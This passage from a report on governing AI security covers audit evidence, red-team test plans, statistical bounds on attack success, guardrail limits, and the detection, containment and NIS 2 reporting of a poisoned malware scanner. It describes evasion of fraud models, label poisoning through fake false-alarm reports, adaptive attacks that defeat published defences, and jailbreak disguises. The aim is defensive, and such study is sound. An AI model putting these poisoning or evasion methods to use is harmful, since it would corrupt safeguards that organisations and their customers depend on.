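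Letter (f) of NIS 2 requires procedures for assessing whether security measures work. The Commission's October 2024 regulation for digital providers also requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how, when and who will do it. Neither law prescribes a test for a model, but supervisors can ask for audit results and the evidence behind them, so an organisation should keep its raw test results, including failures.

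*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a framework groups work by function, as the AI RMF does, it can be difficult to evaluate which threats the work covers. A simple remedy is to file the evidence by attack, so that a lack of evidence on model extraction, for example, shows up as an empty folder.

### An audit passed by a weak model

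Suppose the lender has brought its fraud model into the scope of its certificate and written its own control, "test the model against altered applications before every release". The procedure requires the model to flag all 50 altered applications in the test. The auditor reads the procedure, picks four of the year's 52 releases and finds a signed report for each, with a score of 50 out of 50. The auditor has done the job properly, and the lender passes.

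But a data scientist wrote the 50 applications in an afternoon, mostly by misspelling employers' names, which hardly affects the score. A fraudster who varies the occupation and loan size still gets through within 40 applications. The audit established that the lender has a procedure and follows it, but it did not establish that the model resists attack.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
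|---|---|
| Does a procedure exist? | An approved document |
| Do staff follow it? | Dated reports for a sample of releases |
| Can the test detect a weak model? | A failed result from a model known to be weak |
| Does the model resist attack? | Results from skilled testers who tried to defeat its particular defences |

The lender could have discovered the problem by running the test on an old model that fraudsters had already evaded. If that model also scores 50 out of 50, the test is useless. Measure 2.13 of the AI RMF, which covers the effectiveness of the tests themselves, calls for this kind of check. An auditor needs no knowledge of machine learning to ask whether any model has ever failed the test.

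### A test plan

The lender should write down the terms of a test before starting it, including the result it would accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

| Item | The lender's choice |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | First round: sees only whether an application passes. Second round: has a full copy of the model |
| Budget | Two testers for ten days; up to 40 attempts per application |
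| Success | An application that the model used to flag now passes, and the loan would still reach the fraudster |
| Baseline | The same attack on the model without adversarial training |
| Acceptable result | At most 10% of applications get through in the first round |
| Retest trigger | A new base model, input field or threshold; a confirmed evasion; a relevant new attack; or six months |

The attack's success rate should count only fraud that the model catches before the attack, because the model misses some fraud anyway. Suppose the testers start with 300 applications that the lender knows are fraudulent. The model flags 240 of them and misses 60. The testers alter the 240, and 36 get through. The attack's success rate is therefore 36 ÷ 240 = 15%, which is above the lender's limit. Counting all 96 missed applications would give 32%, but that figure would include the model's ordinary errors.

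The lender cannot interpret the 15% without running the same attack on the undefended model. If 60% of applications get past that model, adversarial training has made a large difference. If only 16% do, the training has done almost nothing, and the attack was probably weak.

The testers should work on a separate copy of the system. The lender retrains on the applications it receives, so 240 altered applications sent through the public form could end up in its training data. The candidate controls in NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI include separate test environments and penetration testing.

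MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) recommends that independent parties test high-risk systems before the US executive branch acquires them, and again while they are in use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for giving red teams a wider task. It traces red teaming to strategic exercises that challenged a project's assumptions before it went ahead, whereas AI red teams usually test something already built. The lender's testers could therefore also question whether a model should approve large loans without human review.

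### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose testers send 300 malicious emails to the hospital's assistant and none of them causes a harmful action. The success rate in the test is zero, but the true rate may be higher. To find the 95% upper bound, the testers look for the rate p at which 300 independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%, or about 1%

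If attackers then send 10,000 similar emails, about 100 could still succeed. This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. The upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts in the test.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound | Possible successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
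| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A few successes raise the bound quickly. With one success in 300 it is about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers wrote ten emails and reworded each one 30 times, the results may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts, for which the bound is 26%. The assistant may also be weaker on some tasks than the overall figure suggests. If the 300 emails cover ten of its tasks equally, each task has had only 30 attempts, so the bound for prescriptions alone is 9.5%. NIST recommends looking beyond averages for pockets of failure that could have serious consequences.

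Testers should measure the effect of repeated attempts directly. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt and 63% over a hundred attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate over a hundred would have been 99%. Some attacks were probably much harder than others, however often the testers repeated them.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

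The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose 50 of a million possible wordings of a malicious email would fool the assistant. Testers who choose 300 wordings at random have only a 1.5% chance of including one of the 50. They will probably report no successes and a bound of 1%, which is correct for random wordings because the true rate is 0.005%.

An attacker can see which emails get a partial response, change those and try again, rather than choosing at random. Once they find a wording that works, they can send it every time, and their success rate may approach 100%. Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

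The testers should therefore adapt their attacks too, and report how much effort a successful attack took. If they fail, the sample size is the number of teams, not the number of emails. If five independent teams each spend ten days on the assistant and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Five failures by skilled teams are still stronger evidence than 300 failed emails from a fixed list, but a sixth team might still succeed.

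### NIST's mathematical result

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters, policies and other checks that block prohibited requests. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who also led the taxonomy of attacks, first released the proof as a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026.

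The proof makes these assumptions:

- The attack arrives as a prompt to a chatbot or agent. Data poisoning and the evasion of a fraud model are outside its scope.
- A fixed policy determines which prompts the system blocks, and computer programs enforce it.
- Prompts can be of any length, and computing power is unlimited. A second version of the theorem limits the length of prompts.
- The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a prohibited prompt by adding harmless text.

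The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Choose a large number, such as a million. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some blocked prompts must therefore need a longer program to produce them.
2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof that one particular prompt, x, needs a program longer than a million bits.
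3. Write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, then outputs the prompt. Its instructions might take 10,000 bits, plus about 20 bits to store the number one million.
4. This short program outputs x, although x was supposed to need more than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

The argument shows that a given checker cannot verify some true statements about blocked prompts. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from this, because a filter can block a prompt without proving how long a program is needed to produce it. For example, a chatbot that refuses every prompt is useless, but no attack gets past it, and the theorem applies to its guardrails too. The version for limited prompts has a further problem. In one of its two cases the chosen statement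 is false, so the checker's failure to verify it does not reveal an unprovable truth.

NIST's practical conclusion may still be right for any system people would want to use. Vassilev describes many ways to disguise a prohibited request, including poetry, role-play, gradual escalation and pictures made of text characters, and nobody could test every prompt that fits into a modern model. The success of adaptive attacks on published defences supports the conclusion better than the theorem does. The theorem also gives no method of attack, success rate or cost, so a supplier cannot use it to excuse a poor test result.

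NIST recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This economic argument does not depend on the theorem. If a fraudster spends $3,000 finding a way past the lender's model and each loan is worth $2,000, the fraudster loses $1,000 if the lender closes the gap after one loan but gains $17,000 if the lender closes it after ten.

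A related theorem has a clearer connection to testing. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. One rule is that a program must never take a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Watching a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no method that relies on checkable evidence can clear every program that obeys the rule.

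In one of the paper's examples, a program searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, but proving it safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproven claim. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstacle to be "adversarial rather than typical". Random tests are therefore likely to miss such cases, as well as the 50 wordings that fool the assistant.

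Pérez-Acle neither claims that real agents fail nor estimates how often they might. The paper also offers a way round the problem. Instead of trying to judge every program, a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For the hospital's assistant, this might mean approving ten specific actions and refusing all others.

### Accepting residual risk

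The lender's test left 15% of altered applications getting through, so it has to strengthen the model or decide whether to accept the risk. Suppose it receives 100 fraudulent applications a month, worth $2,000 each, and the model flags 80 of them when they are unaltered. If a quarter of the fraudsters alter their applications as skilfully as the testers did, the added loss is:

80 × 25% × 15% = 3 loans a month, or $72,000 a year

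If all of them do, it is 12 loans a month, or $288,000 a year.

The lender should test its checks together before multiplying their failure rates. If a payroll check catches 90% of altered applications and the model catches 85%, only 10% × 15% = 1.5% get past both, provided that the two fail independently. But a fraudster with forged payslips may fool both. Ee and colleagues describe an extreme case of safeguards failing together. In 1961, a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, and the accident defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them.

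Under ISO/IEC 27001, the owner of each risk must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. In the AI RMF, NIST makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks and calls for a record of the residual risks to end users and to organisations that acquire the system. Under NIS 2, the management body approves the security measures. For digital providers, the October 2024 regulation requires that body, or someone with the authority to manage the risk, to accept the residual risk. The data scientist who built the model should therefore supply the evidence but not sign the acceptance.

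The lender's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Fraudsters alter applications to get past the fraud model |
| Evidence | November 2026 test: 36 of 240 altered applications passed, with up to 40 attempts each |
| Not tested | Attacks by someone with a copy of the model |
| Estimated loss | $72,000 to $288,000 a year |
| Others affected | People whose identities the fraudsters use |
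| Reason for accepting | Reviewing every application by hand would cost $400,000 a year |
| Conditions | Manual review of loans above $5,000; a short attack test after every retraining |
| Accepted by | Chief executive, because the high estimate exceeds the head of fraud's limit of $100,000 |
| Expires | 31 May 2027, or on any retest trigger |
| If nobody renews it | Manual review of all loans above $1,000 |

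None of the three frameworks sets an expiry date for a risk acceptance, although ISO/IEC 27001 requires new risk assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes. A date is still worth adding because an acceptance without one can outlast the evidence behind it. Missing the date also needs a consequence, such as the lower limit for manual review, or people will ignore it. The short test after retraining matters because the lender's model changes every Sunday, so an acceptance that covered only the tested version would be out of date within a week.

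The lender should also record why it considers a loss of this size tolerable. NIST suggests documenting how the organisation sets its risk tolerance, and adjusting that tolerance as monitoring produces new information. Even with a signed form, a supervisor under NIS 2 can still find that an organisation accepted a risk it should have reduced.

### Whether certification reduces incidents

Evidence that certification prevents incidents is thin, and most of it concerns conventional security. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic security, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, though organisations that choose to get certified may already have been more careful. The economist Benjamin Edelman found the opposite pattern for website privacy seals in the 2000s. Sites with the best-known seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy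 as sites without it, probably because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and the checks were lax.

Neither finding is about ISO/IEC 27001, NIS 2 or the AI RMF, and there seems to be no comparable evidence on attacks against AI models. Counts of reported incidents could also be misleading, because certified organisations may be better at noticing attacks. Suppose attackers poison the models of 60 out of 1,000 certified companies and 100 out of 1,000 uncertified ones. If the certified companies notice 80% of the attacks and the others notice 40%, the records will show 48 incidents at certified companies and 40 at uncertified ones, although the certified companies suffered 40% fewer attacks.

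A better study would have the same red team attack models from both groups without knowing which companies were certified. Its results would not depend on anyone noticing or reporting an incident. It would still need to compare companies of similar size and with similar security budgets, because otherwise the effect of higher spending could be mistaken for the effect of certification.

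## Detecting, containing and reporting an attack

An organisation that accepts some residual risk has to prepare for a successful attack. The organisation may not notice the attack for months, because a poisoned or evaded model keeps running and responding on time.

Suppose a Belgian company with 60 staff scans email attachments for 900 business customers. Its model classifies 200,000 attachments a day as safe or malicious. Customers can report a blocked file as a false alarm, and the company uses these reports as labels when it retrains the model every Sunday. A criminal group opens 30 trial accounts, sends its own malware through them and reports every blocked file as a false alarm.

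### Signals of an attack

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A few accounts supply most of the false-alarm reports | Poisoning | A customer has installed unusual software that the scanner keeps blocking |
| The score on an unchanged test falls after retraining | Poisoning | The new training set left out some older examples |
| One account sends many near-copies of a blocked file until one passes | Evasion | A software developer is trying to get a legitimate program accepted |
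| Customers report more infections while the model blocks fewer files | Poisoning or evasion | Malware has changed since the last retraining |
| The hash of the model file does not match the record | Replacement of the model | Somebody released a version without recording it |
| An assistant sends data to a new address after reading an outside document | Prompt injection | A user asked it to write to a new contact |

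Conventional security tools would probably catch only the fifth signal. According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services said at a NIST workshop in May that a model's behaviour can drift without triggering conventional alerts.

### Telling an attack from drift

Drift is a change in the data over time that makes a model less accurate, as might happen when malware authors switch to a new file format. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the US National Security Agency and other agencies treat drift and poisoning as separate risks in their joint guidance on AI data. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle* reports their rule of thumb that gradual shifts usually indicate drift, whereas abrupt changes can signal poisoning.

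The rule is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker can add a few false labels a week, and a popular software update can change the data overnight. A more informative check compares an old version of the model with the current one on two sets of files: a fixed test set that customers cannot influence, and recent files that the company's own analysts have labelled. The percentages below are invented and show how much of the malware each version catches.

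| Cause | Old model, fixed test | Current model, fixed test | Old model, new malware | Current model, new malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 95% | 94% | 84% | 92% |
| Poisoning | 95% | 81% | 92% | 78% |
| Evasion | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |

If drift is the cause, retraining helps, so the current model does better than the old one on new malware. If the cause is poisoning, the current model does worse than the old one even on files that have not changed, which a change in malware cannot explain. Evasion does not alter either model, but both miss the new files. Drift that retraining has not yet corrected can look the same, so the company has to check its logs for near-copies of blocked files.

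The company should look at each malware family separately, as with the lender's types of fraud. If eight of the 400 malicious files in the fixed test belong to the criminals' family, a model can miss all eight and its overall score will fall by at most two percentage points.

Some organisations use a second model, called a drift detector, to alert them to possible attacks. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, show that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against these detectors, which have a different purpose and design. A company should therefore include the detector in its attack tests rather than assume it will detect any attack that fools the classifier.

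Methods for this kind of monitoring are still immature. In March, NIST (2026) reported on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI systems after release and noted repeated calls for more guidance.

### Logs that must already exist

The company cannot investigate an attack without records from before it began. At the May workshop, James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "often unlogged".

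For digital providers such as this one, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) lists twelve kinds of log to keep where appropriate. They include network traffic, logins, administrators' actions and changes to critical configuration and backup files. None of the twelve is specifically about what a model received or answered. A company could keep them all and still be unable to tell which version of its model passed a malicious file. The regulation does require it to choose which assets to log on the basis of its risk assessment, so a company that has listed poisoning as a risk has a reason to add:

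- For every decision: the time, the account, a hash of the input, the model version, the score and the final action.
- For every label: who set it, when, and the previous value.
- For every training run: the versions of the data and code, the settings, the test results and the hash of the resulting model.
- For every release: who approved it and when it went live.
- For every assistant or agent: the prompts, the documents it retrieved, the actions it took and anything it wrote to memory.
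- For every later outcome, such as a confirmed infection: a link to the original decision.

At one kilobyte per decision, the scanner's log would be about 73 gigabytes a year. Full copies of the attachments, at one megabyte each, would be 73 terabytes and contain a lot of customers' private correspondence. The company could store a hash of every attachment and full copies only of the files it uses for training. A hospital has to be even more careful, because its assistant's prompts contain patients' details.

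Companies also need to keep logs for longer than an attack may go unnoticed. If a company takes six months to notice poisoning, logs kept for only 90 days will not show how it began. The regulation requires companies to back up their logs and protect them against unauthorised changes. Companies must also synchronise their systems' clocks as far as feasible, so that investigators can put events from different systems in order.

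### Containing the attack

The regulation divides the response to an incident into containment, eradication and recovery. For the poisoned scanner, the steps would be:

1. Suspend retraining and automatic releases. Otherwise next Sunday's run may learn from more false labels. The company can keep collecting reports, but should store them separately.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the training data, weights, code and logs to storage that nobody can alter, and record their hashes. The poisoned model is worth keeping because investigators can use it to test which files it lets through.
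3. Switch to a fallback. This could be an earlier model, a simple rule such as "hold every attachment that contains a program", or human review. If the poisoned model is doing serious harm, this step should come first.
4. Find the last clean version. The 30 accounts sent their first false report on Monday 9 November 2026, so the version of Sunday 8 November is the best candidate.
5. Remove the false labels and retrain. The company should start from the clean version or from scratch, because the poisoned weights may keep what they learned.
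6. Retest. The new model should do as well as the 8 November version on the fixed test, catch the criminals' files and withstand a repeat of the attack.
7. Check past decisions. The poisoned versions scanned about 16 million attachments between 15 November and 3 February. Replacing the model does not remove the malware that customers have already received, so the company has to compare its logged hashes with those of known malware and warn the customers concerned.

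The trade-off in step 3 is that an old model may catch less new malware on average than the poisoned one. But the average understates the danger of the poisoned model, because criminals who know which files it misses will send more of them. A human reviewer or a strict rule could cover the malware family that the poisoned model misses, while the old model handles everything else.

Step 4 is harder if nobody knows when the poisoning began. The company can test the version halfway through the suspect period, then repeat this on the half in which the poisoning began. With 52 weekly versions, this takes at most six tests if the test can detect the poison and every version after the first poisoned one is also poisoned. Like the online lender, the company must also have kept enough old versions.

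The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics recommends rolling back to a validated version if the error followed a model update. That advice suits a sudden failure, but in a slow attack it may not be obvious which update, if any, caused the error.

Rolling back to an earlier model does little against evasion, because an input that fools one model often fools its predecessors. The company would do better to suspend the accounts that are probing the scanner, hide its scores, add a separate check and train the next version on the files that got through. Containing an agent means withdrawing its permissions and credentials. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued at the workshop that responders have to contain agents according to what they may do, not which part of the network they are on. For systems that store text, the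 Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* adds decisions about whether to purge poisoned memory and whether to rebuild the document database.

### Why restoring a backup may fail

Backups may not help an organisation recover from data poisoning, because the poisoning can go unnoticed for longer than the organisation keeps them. They work well after a flood or a ransomware attack, when the damage is obvious and the previous day's copy is usually good.

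Suppose the scanning company backs up its training data every night and keeps 30 copies. When it discovers the false labels on 3 February 2027, its oldest copy is from early January, about eight weeks after the first false report. So every backup contains poisoned data, and a model trained on any of them would learn from it again.

The regulation requires regular integrity checks and restore tests on backups. All 30 copies would pass both, because neither shows whether the labels were right when the company saved each copy.

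The company needs some copies that are older than its longest likely delay in noticing an attack. It took 86 days to notice this one, so 30 was too few. Keeping one copy a month for two years would require only 24 copies. The company could instead store every label change as a new entry without overwriting the old one, so that it could reconstruct the dataset as it stood on any date. Old copies take up space, and data protection law may limit how long the company can keep those that contain personal data.

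### Reporting under NIS 2

Article 23 of NIS 2 requires essential and important organisations to report significant incidents to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, where applicable, another competent authority. For the scanning company, the dates could be:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February 2027, 09:00 | A customer reports that the scanner let ransomware through, and the company begins to investigate |
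| Wednesday 3 February, 15:00 | An analyst connects the 30 accounts and finds their labels in the training data; the company is now aware of a significant incident |
| Thursday 4 February, 15:00 | Deadline for the early warning, 24 hours after awareness |
| Friday 5 February, 11:00 | The company submits its incident notification |
| Saturday 6 February, 15:00 | Deadline for the notification, 72 hours after awareness |
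| Friday 5 March | Deadline for the final report, one month after the company submitted the notification |

The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the incident, not when it sends the early warning, and they include the weekend. If the company submits its notification a day early, its final report is also due a day earlier.

In the early warning, which can be short, the company states, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, along with any indicators of compromise, such as hashes of the attackers' files. The final report describes the incident in detail, including its likely cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company submits a progress report then and the final report within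 a month of dealing with the incident.

The CSIRT should respond to the early warning within 24 hours if possible, and give advice if the company asks. Where appropriate, the company must also tell its customers if the incident is likely to affect their service.

### Is a slowly degraded model a "significant incident"?

Regulation 2024/2690 sets out which incidents are significant for certain digital providers, including cloud, managed service and managed security companies. The scanning company is a managed security service provider, so the general criteria in Article 3 and the specific ones in Article 10 apply to it.

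The downtime criteria cover a service that is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or has limited availability for many users for more than an hour. They do not apply to the poisoned scanner, which never stopped or slowed down.

Article 10(c) fits better. Under it, an incident is significant if a suspected malicious action compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to the service, with no minimum number of users, size of loss or speed of decline. If a company employee had corrupted the labels by accident, the incident would have been significant under Article 10(d) only if it affected more than 5% of the service's users in the EU, or more than a million of them.

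| Cause of the decline | Significant? |
|---|---|
| Criminals submit false labels | Probably, under Article 10(c) |
| Criminals alter attachments to evade an unchanged model | Uncertain; it depends on whether a wrong verdict counts as compromised data |
| Malware changes, with no attack on the model or its data | Probably not, unless the loss or harm is large, and it may not be an incident at all |

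It would be risky for the company to argue that even the first case falls outside Article 10(c) because it stored each false report exactly as the customer sent it. The labels are wrong because somebody set out to corrupt the service, and a supervisor is unlikely to accept that storing them accurately is enough to exclude the case.

In the evasion case, the financial criterion may decide whether the incident is significant. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The company's turnover is €8 million, so its limit is €400,000. Compensation to customers, overtime, lost revenue and the cost of investigators all count towards the loss, but fines and later security improvements do not.

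Under Article 4, incidents that happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause count together as one significant incident if their combined loss exceeds the limit. Suppose every infection that gets past the scanner costs the company €50,000. One is well below the limit, but nine within six months cost €450,000. The company must check for such patterns every quarter, and it will find this one only if it has recorded that the same weakness in the model caused all nine infections.

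Theft of a model can count as a significant incident even if the model performs as well as before, because Article 3 includes the exfiltration of trade secrets. It also covers incidents that have caused, or could cause, a death or considerable damage to someone's health.

Hospitals, power companies and most other organisations under NIS 2 are outside this regulation. They apply the directive's more general test of whether an incident has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that AI-related incidents may already require notification when they affect essential services. A diagnostic model that gradually misses more tumours could meet the test even if the hospital's computers are all working normally. National authorities may publish their own thresholds, so the hospital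 should check these in advance.

### When awareness begins

The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a significant incident, not when the attack begins or at the first alarm. According to recital 31 of the regulation, a company becomes aware when, after an initial assessment, it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred.

A falling test score alone is probably not enough to suspect malice, because it could have an innocent cause. By 3 February the company had much stronger evidence, because it knew that 30 connected accounts had corrupted its labels. It did not need to know who controlled the accounts, since Article 10(c) requires only suspected malice.

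The company cannot delay the deadline by choosing not to investigate. It has to assess suspicious events in a timely manner, including those reported by a customer, authority or journalist. If its score on the fixed test had already fallen sharply in December and nobody had looked into it, a supervisor could find that the company had breached that duty, regardless of when it became aware of the incident. The regulation does not define "timely" in hours, so the company should set its own limit, such as two working days to compare the old and new models, and record who decided what and when.

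If a company is in doubt, it is usually safer to send the early warning. Under Article 23, notifying does not in itself increase the company's liability, and the company can correct its first assessment in the later incident notification. But reporting every drop in accuracy would waste both the company's time and the CSIRT's.

### The planned single reporting point

One attack may require several reports. If the scanner also leaked personal data, the company might have to notify a data protection authority. The proposed Digital Omnibus would create a single reporting portal run by ENISA. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, it would cover six sets of rules, including the Cyber Resilience Act. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the proposal did not include AI incident reporting, so a provider with duties under the AI Act might still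 have to report separately.

Companies would send their reports to the proposed portal, which would forward each one to the right national body, but the existing triggers, contents and deadlines in Article 23 would remain (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*). The Commission also plans to keep direct ties between companies and national regulators and to give member states a formal role in the portal's design (Tar and Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform*, 2026). Six countries, including France and Germany, set out their views in March in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026).

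Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on the plan, so the scanning company should keep the address of its national reporting channel in its incident plan. It should also keep a paper copy in case an attack takes down its systems.

### Incident requirements in ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI RMF

Neither of the voluntary frameworks has a reporting deadline, but each contains something that NIS 2 leaves open.

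| | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 5.24: plan for incidents and assign roles | Manage 4.1: plan monitoring, incident response and recovery |
| Deciding what counts as an incident | 5.25: assess security events | No specific procedure |
| Response | 5.26: follow documented procedures | Manage 2.4: be able to override or switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use |
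| Evidence | 5.28: identify, collect and preserve it | Manage 4.3: document how the organisation tracks and responds to incidents |
| Telling others | 5.5: maintain contact with authorities | Manage 4.3: inform relevant people, including affected communities |
| Learning | 5.27: use the lessons to improve controls | Manage 4.2: build improvements into updates |

ISO/IEC 27001 is stronger on evidence and routine, and an auditor can check whether staff followed the procedure. But the procedure starts only after a security event, so it never starts if staff treat a falling detection rate as a quality problem for the data scientists. The AI RMF suits this case better because under it an organisation can switch off a model that gives bad results before it knows whether anyone attacked it. An organisation could combine the two by adding the model's alarms, such as a three-point fall on the fixed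 test, to the list of events it assesses under control 5.25.

A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 system can build on it for NIS 2. The Commission drew on the standard when it wrote the technical requirements of Regulation 2024/2690, and ENISA publishes a spreadsheet that maps those requirements to standards. The company would still have to add the reporting deadlines and thresholds.

### The gaps that NIST's workshop found

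The May workshop brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST published its report on the event, IR 8621, on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the areas where the report calls for more work:

- updating NIST's guidance on incident response, SP 800-61
- helping model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring systems and collecting evidence
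- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues revised SP 800-61 in 2025 as *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. People disagree about how much more it needs for AI incidents. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) argues that traditional incident response was not designed for data poisoning, model theft or prompt injection. The coalition's framework includes a playbook for detecting poisoned training data. Saul told the workshop that responding to AI incidents is the same planning cycle with new assets, failure modes and people, such as machine-learning engineers who have never taken part in an incident response. The steps for the poisoned scanner fit the usual stages, which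 supports Saul's view, but a response team that knew only those stages might well have restored a poisoned backup.

The way NIST divides incidents may also make some of them hard to classify at first. At the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories with separate guidance. One covers attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning and adversarial inputs, and the other covers harm from misuse or malfunction. A model that is slowly getting worse could belong to either category until somebody finds the cause. Guidance for the first few hours should therefore be the same for both, which is to stop retraining, save the evidence and switch to a fallback if people are at risk.

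Information sharing is weak partly because few incidents are well documented. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the workshop that current records of AI incidents lack detail about the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts. Turri recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. Mandatory disclosure would produce more complete records, but companies might look less hard for attacks they would have to disclose. Confidential reports could reduce that problem, though other organisations would learn less from them.

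The question of responsibility matters most to organisations that rent their models. If a hospital's rented assistant starts giving dangerous advice, the hospital sees the harm and holds the conversation logs, while the developer holds the weights, the training data and the earlier versions. The hospital can switch the assistant off, but it cannot find the last clean version without the developer's help. The contract should therefore state how quickly the developer will respond, how long it will keep old versions and which logs it will hand over.

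## What organisations lack in lower-resourced regulatory settings

When the Belgian scanning company reports its poisoned model, Belgium's national incident response team should answer within 24 hours. A company in any of 55 other countries would have no national team to report to, according to the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), for which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, assessed 194 countries in 2023 and 2024.

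A lower-resourced regulatory setting is a country or sector where cybersecurity law, supervision, accredited auditors, incident response teams or specialists are scarce. National income is only a rough guide to this scarcity. Some middle-income countries have active incident response teams, while a small company in a rich country may have no staff who have heard of data poisoning.

### What the frameworks take for granted

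NIS 2 relies mostly on the state, which has to pass a law, supervise organisations and run a response team. ISO/IEC 27001 certification relies on a market of certifiers. The AI RMF needs neither, but an organisation using it must have staff who can turn the framework's general outcomes into tests. NIST also assumes in its draft overlay for predictive AI that nearly 300 ordinary controls are already in place.

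The table shows how often these things are missing. The figure for certifiers comes from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025), an association of the bodies that check certifiers. The other figures come from ITU.

| What the frameworks assume | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A legal duty | 104 of 194 countries had regulations on critical infrastructure |
| A supervisor | 54% had a body responsible for the cybersecurity of critical information infrastructure |
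| A response team | 89% of high-income countries had a national team, but only 46% of low-income ones |
| Accredited certifiers | Recognised accreditation bodies covered 100 economies at the end of 2024 |
| Skilled staff | 123 countries offered training for cybersecurity professionals |
| Affordable standards | No comparable count |
| An existing security baseline | 0.43% of African providers used DNSSEC, which authenticates the answers to domain name lookups, against 11.28% in Europe |

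These figures probably overstate what an organisation can rely on, because ITU records whether a measure exists, not how well it works. Its top tier of 46 countries includes Kenya, Serbia, Brazil and Bangladesh as well as Germany and the United States. A hospital in one of these countries may still find that its national team has no one who can examine a poisoned model. A country may also have a supervisor that carries out few inspections. Of the 83 countries that had a national cybersecurity strategy with an action plan, 19 had carried out no national cybersecurity audits.

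An organisation in a country without an accreditation body can hire a certifier from abroad, but it may have to pay for flights and interpreters, often in a foreign currency. It should also check who accredited the certifier. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and a notice on its archived page *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

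Training more people may not end the staff shortage. ITU cites an industry estimate that the world's cybersecurity workforce grew by 8.7% between 2022 and 2023, while the gap between the workers needed and those available grew by 12.6%. Even fewer people understand both security and machine learning, and a foreign employer can hire them remotely for more than a local hospital could pay.

The cost of standards is a smaller obstacle. NIST's publications, EU laws and ETSI's standards are free to download, whereas ISO charges more than 100 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 27001 and more again for the guidance on its controls. It is unclear how many organisations these prices deter.

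Gaps in basic security are more serious. Depending on the region, 14% to 35% of mail services encrypted messages in transit weakly or not at all. An organisation with that problem should fix it before spending anything on adversarial training.

### What certificate counts show

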